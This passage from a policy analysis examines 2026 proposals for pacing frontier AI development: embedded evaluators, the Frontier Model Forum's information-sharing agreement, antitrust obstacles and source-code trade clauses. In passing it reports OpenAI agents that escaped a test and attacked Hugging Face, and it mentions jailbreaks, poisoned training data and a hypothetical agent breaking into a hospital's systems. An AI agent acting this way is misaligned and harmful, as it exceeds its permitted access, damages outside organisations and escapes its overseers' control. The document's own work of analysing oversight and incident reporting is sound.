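Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and could set different terms for each. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack messages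 and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has better terms for publication than for access. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

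These projects are useful for safety research, but they leave a large gap for an agreement on pace because METR's alignment assessment covers a single training run. The assessment could show that OpenAI handled that run as promised, but Anthropic couldn't learn from it whether another run was under way.

Other companies have promised less. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Hassabis also expressed support, but Google kept releasing models, including four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site critical of the plan. Amodei pointed out that the White House Accord on Super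 Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between Trump and several AI companies, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. OpenAI cited the accord rather than Altman's firmer promise when it announced its programme.

Amodei has a theory of how such practices spread, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI promised its programme in response to Anthropic's, which is some evidence for the theory, though the programme also shows that a competitor can adopt a practice's name more quickly than its substance.

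### Measuring and limiting speed

The second step, coordination within democratic countries, would require companies to disclose facts about their next models to someone who can compare them. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed government support, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. By November he wanted Congress to impose the limits itself.

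His outline covers only frontier companies. They would assess a new model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. All frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.

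The most novel part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which it could not use that model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period. To check compliance, an agency or evaluator would need the date training ended, test results showing how far the model surpassed earlier ones, and records of every project that used it, any of which could hide a breach if falsified.

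Amodei would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a limit on computing power, but he left the threshold values to a qualified agency. Any threshold needs a common measure of capability. He welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. OpenAI has released figures on its models' perplexity over time. If every developer reported perplexity on the same texts, outsiders could follow how fast the industry was progressing without learning how anyone had trained a model.

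OpenAI disagrees about who should enforce such limits. Diario TI reported that within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a plan to limit superintelligence that relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. Amodei's answer to that approach is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found this conclusive.

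In the meantime, Anthropic has imposed weaker limits on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model only for safety and alignment research. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. He described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking its word.

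### China inside and outside the agreement

The third step is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's other positions. At a lunch with G7 leaders in Évian in June 2026, Amodei asked for structured access to models, meaning access under agreed conditions, and for trade in chips among allies, with China excluded from both. This would give allied governments a reason to cooperate and some knowledge of what the models could do, but would give China neither. Three months later he proposed an agreement on pace that would work much better if China joined.

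Anthropic's writing on China explains the exclusion. In its two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chips are the democracies' main advantage. In September, Amodei therefore supported restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to acquire its abilities). In November he added limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres. He also applauded the US–China incident channel.

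The two positions are compatible if China's part is small. The United States and China could warn each other about incidents without inspecting training runs or Chinese chips. American companies would slow down together under American law, and export controls would slow China, with or without its agreement, to keep it from overtaking them. Only companies in democratic countries would then need to verify that the others were slowing down. Amodei's wording allows for this, since he wants governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible".

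Amodei put American laboratories at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases, yet he thought it would take an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. If the waiting period delayed each generation of models by a full 90 days, two generations would use up about six months of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could continue other research while they waited. But unless export controls widen the lead considerably, it is too short for American companies to take the time Amodei wants on their own. He would need Chinese developers to slow down as well, and some way to check that they had.

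Export controls make that agreement harder to reach. As under the MIRI draft, a Chinese company that declared its chips would expose gaps in the controls, and China would get no chips in return. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". American companies would also struggle to accept reciprocal inspections. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from evaluators it chose, so it would be unlikely to show it to inspectors approved by Beijing.

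A government could give China a reason to disclose by offering to relax some export controls in exchange for verified limits. But Amodei wants the United States to pursue cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which rules out the most obvious concession. The remaining argument is that both countries face a common danger, so China would accept limits to avoid losing control of its own models. That may be enough for China to share incident reports, but it seems unlikely to be enough for it to slow down and open its laboratories while it stays behind.

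### Objections and Anthropic's replies

One objection is that the plan suits Anthropic. A slowdown would preserve the position of whoever is ahead when it starts, and the company has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let incumbents set the terms and shut out new competitors. He also complained that Amodei had given no thought to who would restrain the officials in charge, Freedom Bunker reported.

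Amodei replies that smaller companies would be exempt and that Anthropic has already accepted a six-week delay, which he called "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic's competitors have not matched it. But the company's lobbying weakens his reply. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Anthropic's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, whatever the essays proposed. According to Diario TI, an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state AI laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal law.

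The more damaging objection is that a slowdown rewards cheating. If every honest company waits 90 days, a company that secretly doesn't wait gains 90 days on all of them, and the advantage of cheating grows as more of the others comply. Amodei accepts that a single company refusing to comply could endanger the public, so he wants evaluators to be compulsory and regulators to have the power to block models. Those measures would make cheating riskier for companies subject to American law. For Chinese developers he relies on export controls, which would slow down a developer that cheated but wouldn't reveal the cheating.

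Others think the plan concedes too much to the companies. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

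Mowshowitz wanted to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause by everyone, including China. If fear of China is Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause, reliable checks on Chinese developers would remove that reason, and Anthropic should want those checks enough to offer something in return. If he would reject a pause anyway, better verification would make the slower pace he favors easier to enforce but would not make him willing to slow down further.

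## The Frontier Model Forum: voluntary exchange between companies

Amodei wants regulators to make companies let evaluators in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, takes a different approach to the most sensitive safety information, which it believes moves faster and further when sharing is voluntary, confidential and legally protected. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, argued in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, that companies and governments would get quicker and better results from channels they already trust than from new bodies.

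The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to lead to regulatory penalties, lost competitive advantage or lawsuits. If warning a competitor could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to review the warning first, and it might arrive late or not at all.

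### The agreement of March 2025

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the forum's six members, all signed the agreement. All are American or have an American parent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. If Chinese models trail American ones by 6 to 12 months at most, as Amodei estimates, some Chinese developers could meet that test.

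The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as people trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

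Suppose Microsoft's testers find a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. This jailbreak belongs in the first category, so Microsoft can send it to the other members through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum tries to connect the teams that work directly on each risk, so the prompt should reach the people who build Google's filters. They can test it on their own model and block it. The agreement lets recipients use the information for only nine purposes, all meant to improve safety or security, so Google could not use the report to make its model better at biology.

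Release dates, prices and ordinary product plans fall outside all three categories. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's descriptions of the agreement mention no deadline, so a member that kept the jailbreak to itself would apparently not violate the agreement.

Capabilities of concern are the hardest category to share safely, because a warning about an unreleased model also reveals to competitors how far ahead the model is. The limits on use can stop a competitor from training on the report, but they can't stop it from speeding up its own work after reading the report.

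No government and no company outside the Forum receives information under the agreement, which leaves out every independent developer in Europe and Asia. Members may still brief the US government through their own channels. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans in February 2026 for a pilot with other frontier companies. In May the Forum was still working on the pilot and exploring what it might share with governments. Foreign companies may be especially hard to include. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under export control and antitrust law.

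The Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the first year, and that these had helped them improve their models' safety. The channel evidently works, but the Forum did not say how many reports members exchanged or which flaws they fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies contribute.

### Sharing, reporting and response

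In its May 2026 brief, the Forum separated three activities that policymakers often treat as one:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | Within a set period after an incident | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company informing an authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help if needed |
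| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |
| Legal duty | Voluntary | Usually required by law | No separate duty proposed |

The Forum therefore accepts mandatory rules only for incident reporting, and it wants them to be narrow. It says the law should define a reportable incident by specific thresholds or kinds of harm, with input from the companies that would have to report. In its view, companies should generally share near misses and other early signs of trouble through voluntary channels.

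This would leave a large gap, because the Forum would probably class an event like the OpenAI agent's file upload of April 2026 as an early warning, and its members might hear about it while governments did not. OpenAI has since proposed severity levels that would also cover incidents during testing, which suggests that the Forum's members do not all distinguish incidents from early warnings in the same way.

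The Frontier Model Forum also warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if the law expects companies to have already found the root cause. The EU code partly addresses this concern by letting companies update their first report.

A more contentious recommendation is that taking part in information sharing should not itself trigger a duty to report. This is reasonable if the duty depends on the incident itself. A developer whose AI agents broke into a hospital's computer systems would have to report the break-in whether or not it had told the Forum. But if lawmakers exempted everything that members had shared, a company could avoid reporting to a public authority by telling its competitors first. The Forum did not ask for that exemption, though a loosely drafted law could create one.

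### The comparison with cybersecurity

Companies in banking, energy and other industries pool reports of cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres. If one bank identifies a new phishing campaign, the others can block the messages before their employees open them. Meserole said the AI companies' channels complement these centres, and urged policymakers to bring information about frontier models into existing channels before building new ones.

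The comparison with cybersecurity supports legal protection for companies that share information, but gives little support for leaving the matter to them. American businesses share cyber threat information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some liability. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations defended the law in a letter to congressional leaders on 1 November 2026, arguing that how fast companies share depends on the legal certainty it provides. The law also covers sharing with the federal government, which the Forum's agreement leaves out. The law's authorities expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again.

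The 2015 law would not easily cover everything the Forum's members share. It concerns cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so it might protect a report about an attempt to steal model weights, but probably not a finding that a model can help someone grow a virus.

Companies' reasons to stay silent also depend on what they would be reporting. A developer that reports a jailbreak or an escaped agent is disclosing a fault in its own product, unlike a bank that reports a criminal's phishing campaign. Experience in cybersecurity therefore gives some reason to expect AI companies to share information about outside threats, but much less reason to expect them to voluntarily report their own failures.

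### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that its next model will be late, and OpenAI agrees to postpone its own. Customers wait longer for better products, while neither company risks falling behind the other. The companies may have a good safety reason, but a court could still find the agreement unlawful.

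Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warned that plaintiffs could describe a pacing arrangement as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Statutes that encourage joint research offer only partial protection. Sharing a jailbreak is much less risky, because both companies can fix the flaw and go on competing.

Companies have also lacked official guidance on the limits of collaboration. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would normally not challenge. According to the newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies sought comments on new guidelines in 2026 but had not issued any by the summer.

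Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, wrote that Amodei's September request was for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver for their safety talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

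Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because the talks Lehane described seemed to concern cooperation on safety, whereas Amodei also wanted companies to be able to agree on a slower pace. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thought that companies could do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggested. His view supports Lehane on sharing test methods or warnings, but it does not make a joint delay legally safe.

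Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had used Altman's remark and Amodei's request in a complaint accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI. Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement. But new guidelines alone might not reassure companies, since, as this case shows, private plaintiffs can sue even when the government sees no problem.

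The waiver has met resistance in Washington. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption and that the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described Amodei's own request as narrow, but reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies feared it would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request a ruse.

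A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Sharing information about those attempts could help companies work together against distillation. The bill is more limited than Amodei's request and closer to the Forum's agreement, because it would protect warnings about dangers but not an agreement to delay a model.

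Lawmakers have reportedly folded the bill into annual defence legislation, which is also how the House wants to extend the 2015 cyber law. The Senate had not begun floor debate on its defence bill by early November. Even if Congress passed the antitrust exception, it would not protect companies from the competition laws of the EU or other countries. Companies that wanted to include Mistral AI in an exchange, for example, would also need to check European law.

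### The talks of 2026

By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. They were also planning the industry standards body modelled on FINRA, which *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) identified by name. Hassabis had wanted federal oversight of such a body, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were proceeding without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Business Today reported that Altman told employees they could not rely on the US government to lead the effort.

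A standards body could raise more antitrust concerns than the Forum's exchange of warnings. As aicentral pointed out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model is allowed to pass it. Government oversight would give the competitor an authority to complain to.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also worked on a separate, legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* disclosed the negotiations on 21 September. Each company would have looked for weaknesses and hidden dangers through the other's API, the interface that connects customers' software to a model. Neither would have kept the other's data. They had run similar tests in the summer of 2025 and published the weaknesses they found.

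It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic signed the new agreement. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, relaying The Information, cited a person familiar with the talks who could not say whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the Hugging Face attack in July. Both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations as continuing, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote on an investment site that the deal had collapsed. SBS's more cautious account seems safest.

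The proposed terms covered only models already on sale, as Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* noted. This limit would have protected both companies' plans and reduced the antitrust risk, but it would have excluded the models outsiders know least about. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the July incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight, so testing OpenAI's commercial models might not have revealed the problem.

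Musk suggested on 15 September that competing laboratories review one another's models before release. That could catch dangers earlier, but each company would also get an advance look at its competitors' products. Altman has preferred independent evaluators, who have less to gain commercially from what they see.

### Who holds the Forum to account

The main objection to relying on the Forum is that its members choose what to share and answer to no treaty or public body. Their representatives sit on the board that oversees the Forum, and their fees fund it. When the Forum launched, Fortune (2023) reported that it would establish an advisory board within months. The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the AI field, but the current version does not mention one.

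Members can therefore cite the agreement as evidence that they are keeping their Seoul promise to "work toward information sharing", and outsiders cannot check what they withheld. Warnings may also fail to reach those at risk. Hugging Face was not a member when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so a prompt warning through the Forum would have reached OpenAI's competitors but not Hugging Face.

The Forum replies that voluntary exchange is only one part of the system. It accepts a separate role for mandatory incident reports, and argues that a narrow agreement between companies working on the same risks makes the information more useful and keeps members taking part. It intends to include others over time and says it does not lobby.

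This answers the charge that the Forum wants to replace regulation, but not the doubts about accountability. Trusted channels may be fast once they exist, but the Forum took about 20 months from its founding in July 2023 to reach its first agreement. The channel still excludes governments, even though sharing information with them was part of the Forum's original mandate. A government could test the Forum's claims without seeing the secrets by requiring members to disclose how many warnings they exchanged and how long recipients took to act on them.

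## Companies and trade associations that oppose disclosure duties

The Frontier Model Forum would accept a narrow legal duty to report incidents. Other companies and trade associations are more resistant, but they object to different things. Software associations do not want governments to demand source code as a condition of market access. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, distrusts the evaluators who would receive the information. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs rules but does not want the leading laboratories to write them. A change that satisfies one of these opponents may therefore do nothing to reduce the others' opposition.

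### The source-code clause

Industry's longest campaign against compelled disclosure has been in trade law. Some countries required foreign software companies to disclose their source code before doing business there. A government that has seen the code can pass it to a domestic competitor, and the company may never be able to prove it. According to Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation*, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) treated source code demands in China as part of a wider problem of forced technology transfer.

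Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, bars the three governments from requiring the transfer of, or access to, source code owned by a person of another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the chapter defines an algorithm broadly, as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. The full text is in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023).

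Under an exception in the article, a regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code or algorithms and make them available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote states that handing over code in this way does not harm its trade secret status. The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry that buys a model can still ask for the code in the contract.

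Most of the duties in AI agreements would not conflict with the clause, because safety frameworks, test results and incident reports are not source code. The table shows how the clause would apply to demands that a Canadian regulator might make of an American developer.

| Demand | Likely position under Article 19.16 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, or report a break-in within five days | Allowed, since neither requires code |
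| Show the regulator the code of a monitoring system after a break-in | Allowed under the exception, with safeguards |
| File the training code of every new model before it goes on sale | Probably forbidden, unless each filing counts as a specific examination |
| Let a private auditor read the code before the model goes on sale | Doubtful, because the exception covers regulators and courts |
| Hand over the model weights | Unclear, because weights are learned numbers that nobody wrote as code |

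The clause protects only companies from the other member countries. It would not stop the United States from demanding code from OpenAI.

### The American reversal of 2023

The first Trump administration proposed a similar rule in 2019 at the World Trade Organization, in e-commerce talks that about 90 members eventually joined. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO’s Digital Trade Negotiations* described the digital rules of the USMCA and of a Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP, as the most detailed proposals in the talks.

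In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support. USTR (2023) said that many countries, including the United States, were still examining their approaches to source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". Lawder (2023) reported in *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* that the purpose was to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies.

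Trade associations criticized the USTR's reversal in the WTO digital trade talks. BSA (2023), which represents software companies, called it a blow to American workers and industries. BSA had earlier listed source-code protection among its reasons for supporting the USMCA. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2023), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that protectionist or authoritarian ideas about digital trade would fill the gap. Congressional leaders also objected, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). They had some reason to feel bypassed, since Congress had approved these trade objectives by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

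Two weeks later, a group of business associations told the White House that forced disclosure of source code enables "malicious cyberactivity", in a letter the US Chamber of Commerce published as *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023). A second letter, the Chamber's *Association Letter on Digital Trade* (2024), added theft to the risks of forced disclosure.

The risk of theft is a serious objection to disclosure, whoever asks for it. Each government that holds a copy of the code is another place it can be stolen from, and a developer cannot inspect a foreign ministry's security. The objection applies most strongly to training code and weights, and much less to a report that an agent escaped a test, provided the report doesn't describe how.

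### Whether the clause would block AI audits

USTR's appeal to policy space implied that the clause could impede regulation, as critics of the USMCA had been saying for some time. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026* (CUSMA is Canada's name for the treaty) warned that Article 19.16 could hinder efforts by any of the three countries to regulate AI, alone or together. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, thought this was intentional. It said large technology companies had used personal relationships with trade officials to obtain rules that would prevent domestic regulation.

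The critics' case depends largely on the word "specific". Unlike an accident investigator, an auditor of a new AI model often does not know what to look for, because the purpose is to find failures that nobody has noticed. If Canada required every frontier developer, as a standing condition of sale, to keep its training and monitoring code open to inspectors, a developer could object that the exception allows access only for individual investigations. Regulators would then have to wait for a reason to investigate, even though the evidence for one might be in the code.

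The exception in Article 19.16 also refers to making code available to "the regulatory body". Amodei wants the law to require frontier companies to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's assessors already see some source code under contract. A Canadian law that required American companies to give a private evaluator the same access would be harder to defend under the article than one that gave it to officials. Canada might avoid this problem by appointing the evaluators as agents of the regulator.

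Industry responds that the exception already gives regulators what they need. CCIA's vice president for digital trade, Jonathan McHale, said in 2023 that domestic rules against consumer harm "can coexist with these trade rules—as they have for decades". The exception's wording gives him some support, because an inspection or examination does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. A regulator could therefore schedule an examination of a named model before its release. The exception would probably also cover the EU's power to demand code when an evaluation requires it, if the EU were a party.

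The appeal to decades of experience is less convincing. In its statement, CCIA claimed a 25-year record for only one of the three trade rules that USTR had abandoned. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that the USMCA makes access to algorithms "difficult or potentially impossible", but also said that the language was new and untested.

The clause seems likely to block routine filing of code but permit examination of particular models. This hinders AI audits less than it first appears to, because much of what makes a frontier model dangerous is in its weights, and testers can learn a lot by running the model without reading its code. Code matters more for checking a company's claims about itself, such as whether the monitor described in its safety framework covers all its agents. A smaller country might also decide not to risk a trade dispute with the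 United States, even if its lawyers expected to win.

### New trade agreements and the USMCA review

Trump's second administration has restored protection for American source code through bilateral agreements. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) lists ten agreements on reciprocal trade, with partners including Argentina, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Taiwan. Each takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

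Article 3.4 of the agreement with Indonesia, signed in February 2026, may reach further than Article 19.16. It bars Indonesia from requiring American companies to give access to technologies, production processes, source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of entering its market, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including digital trade*. The last phrase could plausibly cover model weights and training methods. An informal guide, Laksonomics' *Indonesia-US ART in Baby Language*, mentions an exception for specific regulatory or judicial needs, with safeguards.

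CCIA (2026) praised the Indonesian agreement, and McHale singled out the promise not to introduce new forms of discrimination against American suppliers. All ten agreements on CCIA's list contain some promise not to discriminate against American digital services. These promises could affect AI rules that don't involve code. For example, if Indonesia required incident reports only from companies that train very large models, most of the companies affected might be American. The American companies could call the rule discriminatory even if Indonesia had chosen the threshold purely for safety.

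If a partner breaks its agreement, the United States can usually seek consultations and then act under its own law. The agreement with Bangladesh expressly allows the United States to raise tariffs again. A foreign government considering a disclosure rule would therefore have to consider the possible effect on its exports, such as textiles, as well as its AI policy.

That threat has become less predictable. The US Supreme Court struck down part of the tariff scheme early in 2026, and Trump imposed a uniform tariff under another law, so countries with agreements paid the same rate as those without. IDN Financials' *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement* reported that Malaysia had pulled out, although CCIA still counted Malaysia's agreement in August. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) expected Indonesia's technology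 clauses to outlast the tariff terms. They might, but a government that gets little tariff relief has less reason to keep its promises about code.

The USMCA is under review. In *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), ITIF, a Washington think tank, listed protection of source code and algorithms among the treaty's most important commitments and the exemption for government procurement among its flaws. Removing that exemption could make it harder for a government to demand code even when it is the customer.

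Neither the United States nor Mexico seems to have published a full proposal on digital trade for the review. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible outcome. Such a letter could help either side, by extending the ban to weights or by confirming that a scheduled safety examination counts as a specific one.

### Meta, xAI and the EU code

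Meta and xAI have objected to disclosure rules outside trade law, though neither rejects every kind of disclosure rule. Both promised to publish a safety framework when they signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also expected it to slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and to hurt European companies that build on them.

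Kaplan's complaint about scope has a reasonable basis. The code covers some cyberattacks and pre-release incidents that the Act may not, as the example of the escaped agents showed. Signatories must also generally use independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company that thinks lawmakers settled its duties in the Act could fairly object to the code adding more.

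The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta is still bound by the Act but gave up the accepted way of showing compliance when it refused to sign. The Commission has also indicated that it may be tougher on companies that did not sign.

xAI signed the safety and security chapter and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said that parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation, and that the copyright chapter overreached. The choice is surprising for a company worried about secrets, because the safety chapter asks for the most sensitive information, including the full model report and incident reports. The transparency chapter mainly concerns documentation of the model, and the copyright chapter concerns a policy for respecting EU copyright law. xAI appears to mind confidential safety reports less than rules that could expose it to claims over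 its training data.

Neither company appears to have changed its position since. Meta was still the best-known absentee in January 2026.

### Distrust of whoever receives the information

A company may be willing to disclose information but object to who receives it. Sacks raised this objection after Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers and named METR as an example. "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," he wrote, as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

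The column developed his point by arguing that some of Anthropic's early investors also fund AI safety groups, and that a federal agency would draw its experts from nonprofits that depend on the same donors. If that is right, it isn't enough that METR takes no money from AI companies, because an evaluator with no funding from Anthropic could still share donors, friends and beliefs with the company's owners. Meta or Nvidia might reasonably hesitate to give such an evaluator their unreleased models.

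The column is an opinion piece with a strong view of the industry, and it gave no example of METR softening a finding about Anthropic or treating a competitor unfairly. But the objection doesn't depend on past misconduct, because companies have to trust whoever receives their information before they know how the recipient will behave. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomed Amodei's appeal but likewise asked who would select the evaluators. A government could address both concerns by publishing the qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators and by letting a company reject an evaluator for cause.

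Companies outside the United States may be reluctant to share information with the US government in particular. The Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 barred even the company's own employees without US citizenship from using them. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said in Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) that the order made the danger of foreign dependence "immediate and tangible". He was speaking about access to models, but foreign companies may also doubt that a government able to cut off foreign customers in an afternoon would protect their secrets.

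The problem is worse for Cohere because it installs models inside its customers' systems, where it cannot read their data. Those customers include banks and defence ministries. If a model failed inside the German defence ministry, Cohere might not find out unless the ministry told it. A report to an American-led standards body could reveal something about German defence as well as Cohere's model. Reporting to the home government, as the Seoul text suggests, would avoid much of this difficulty.

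### Gomez and the rules of the market leaders

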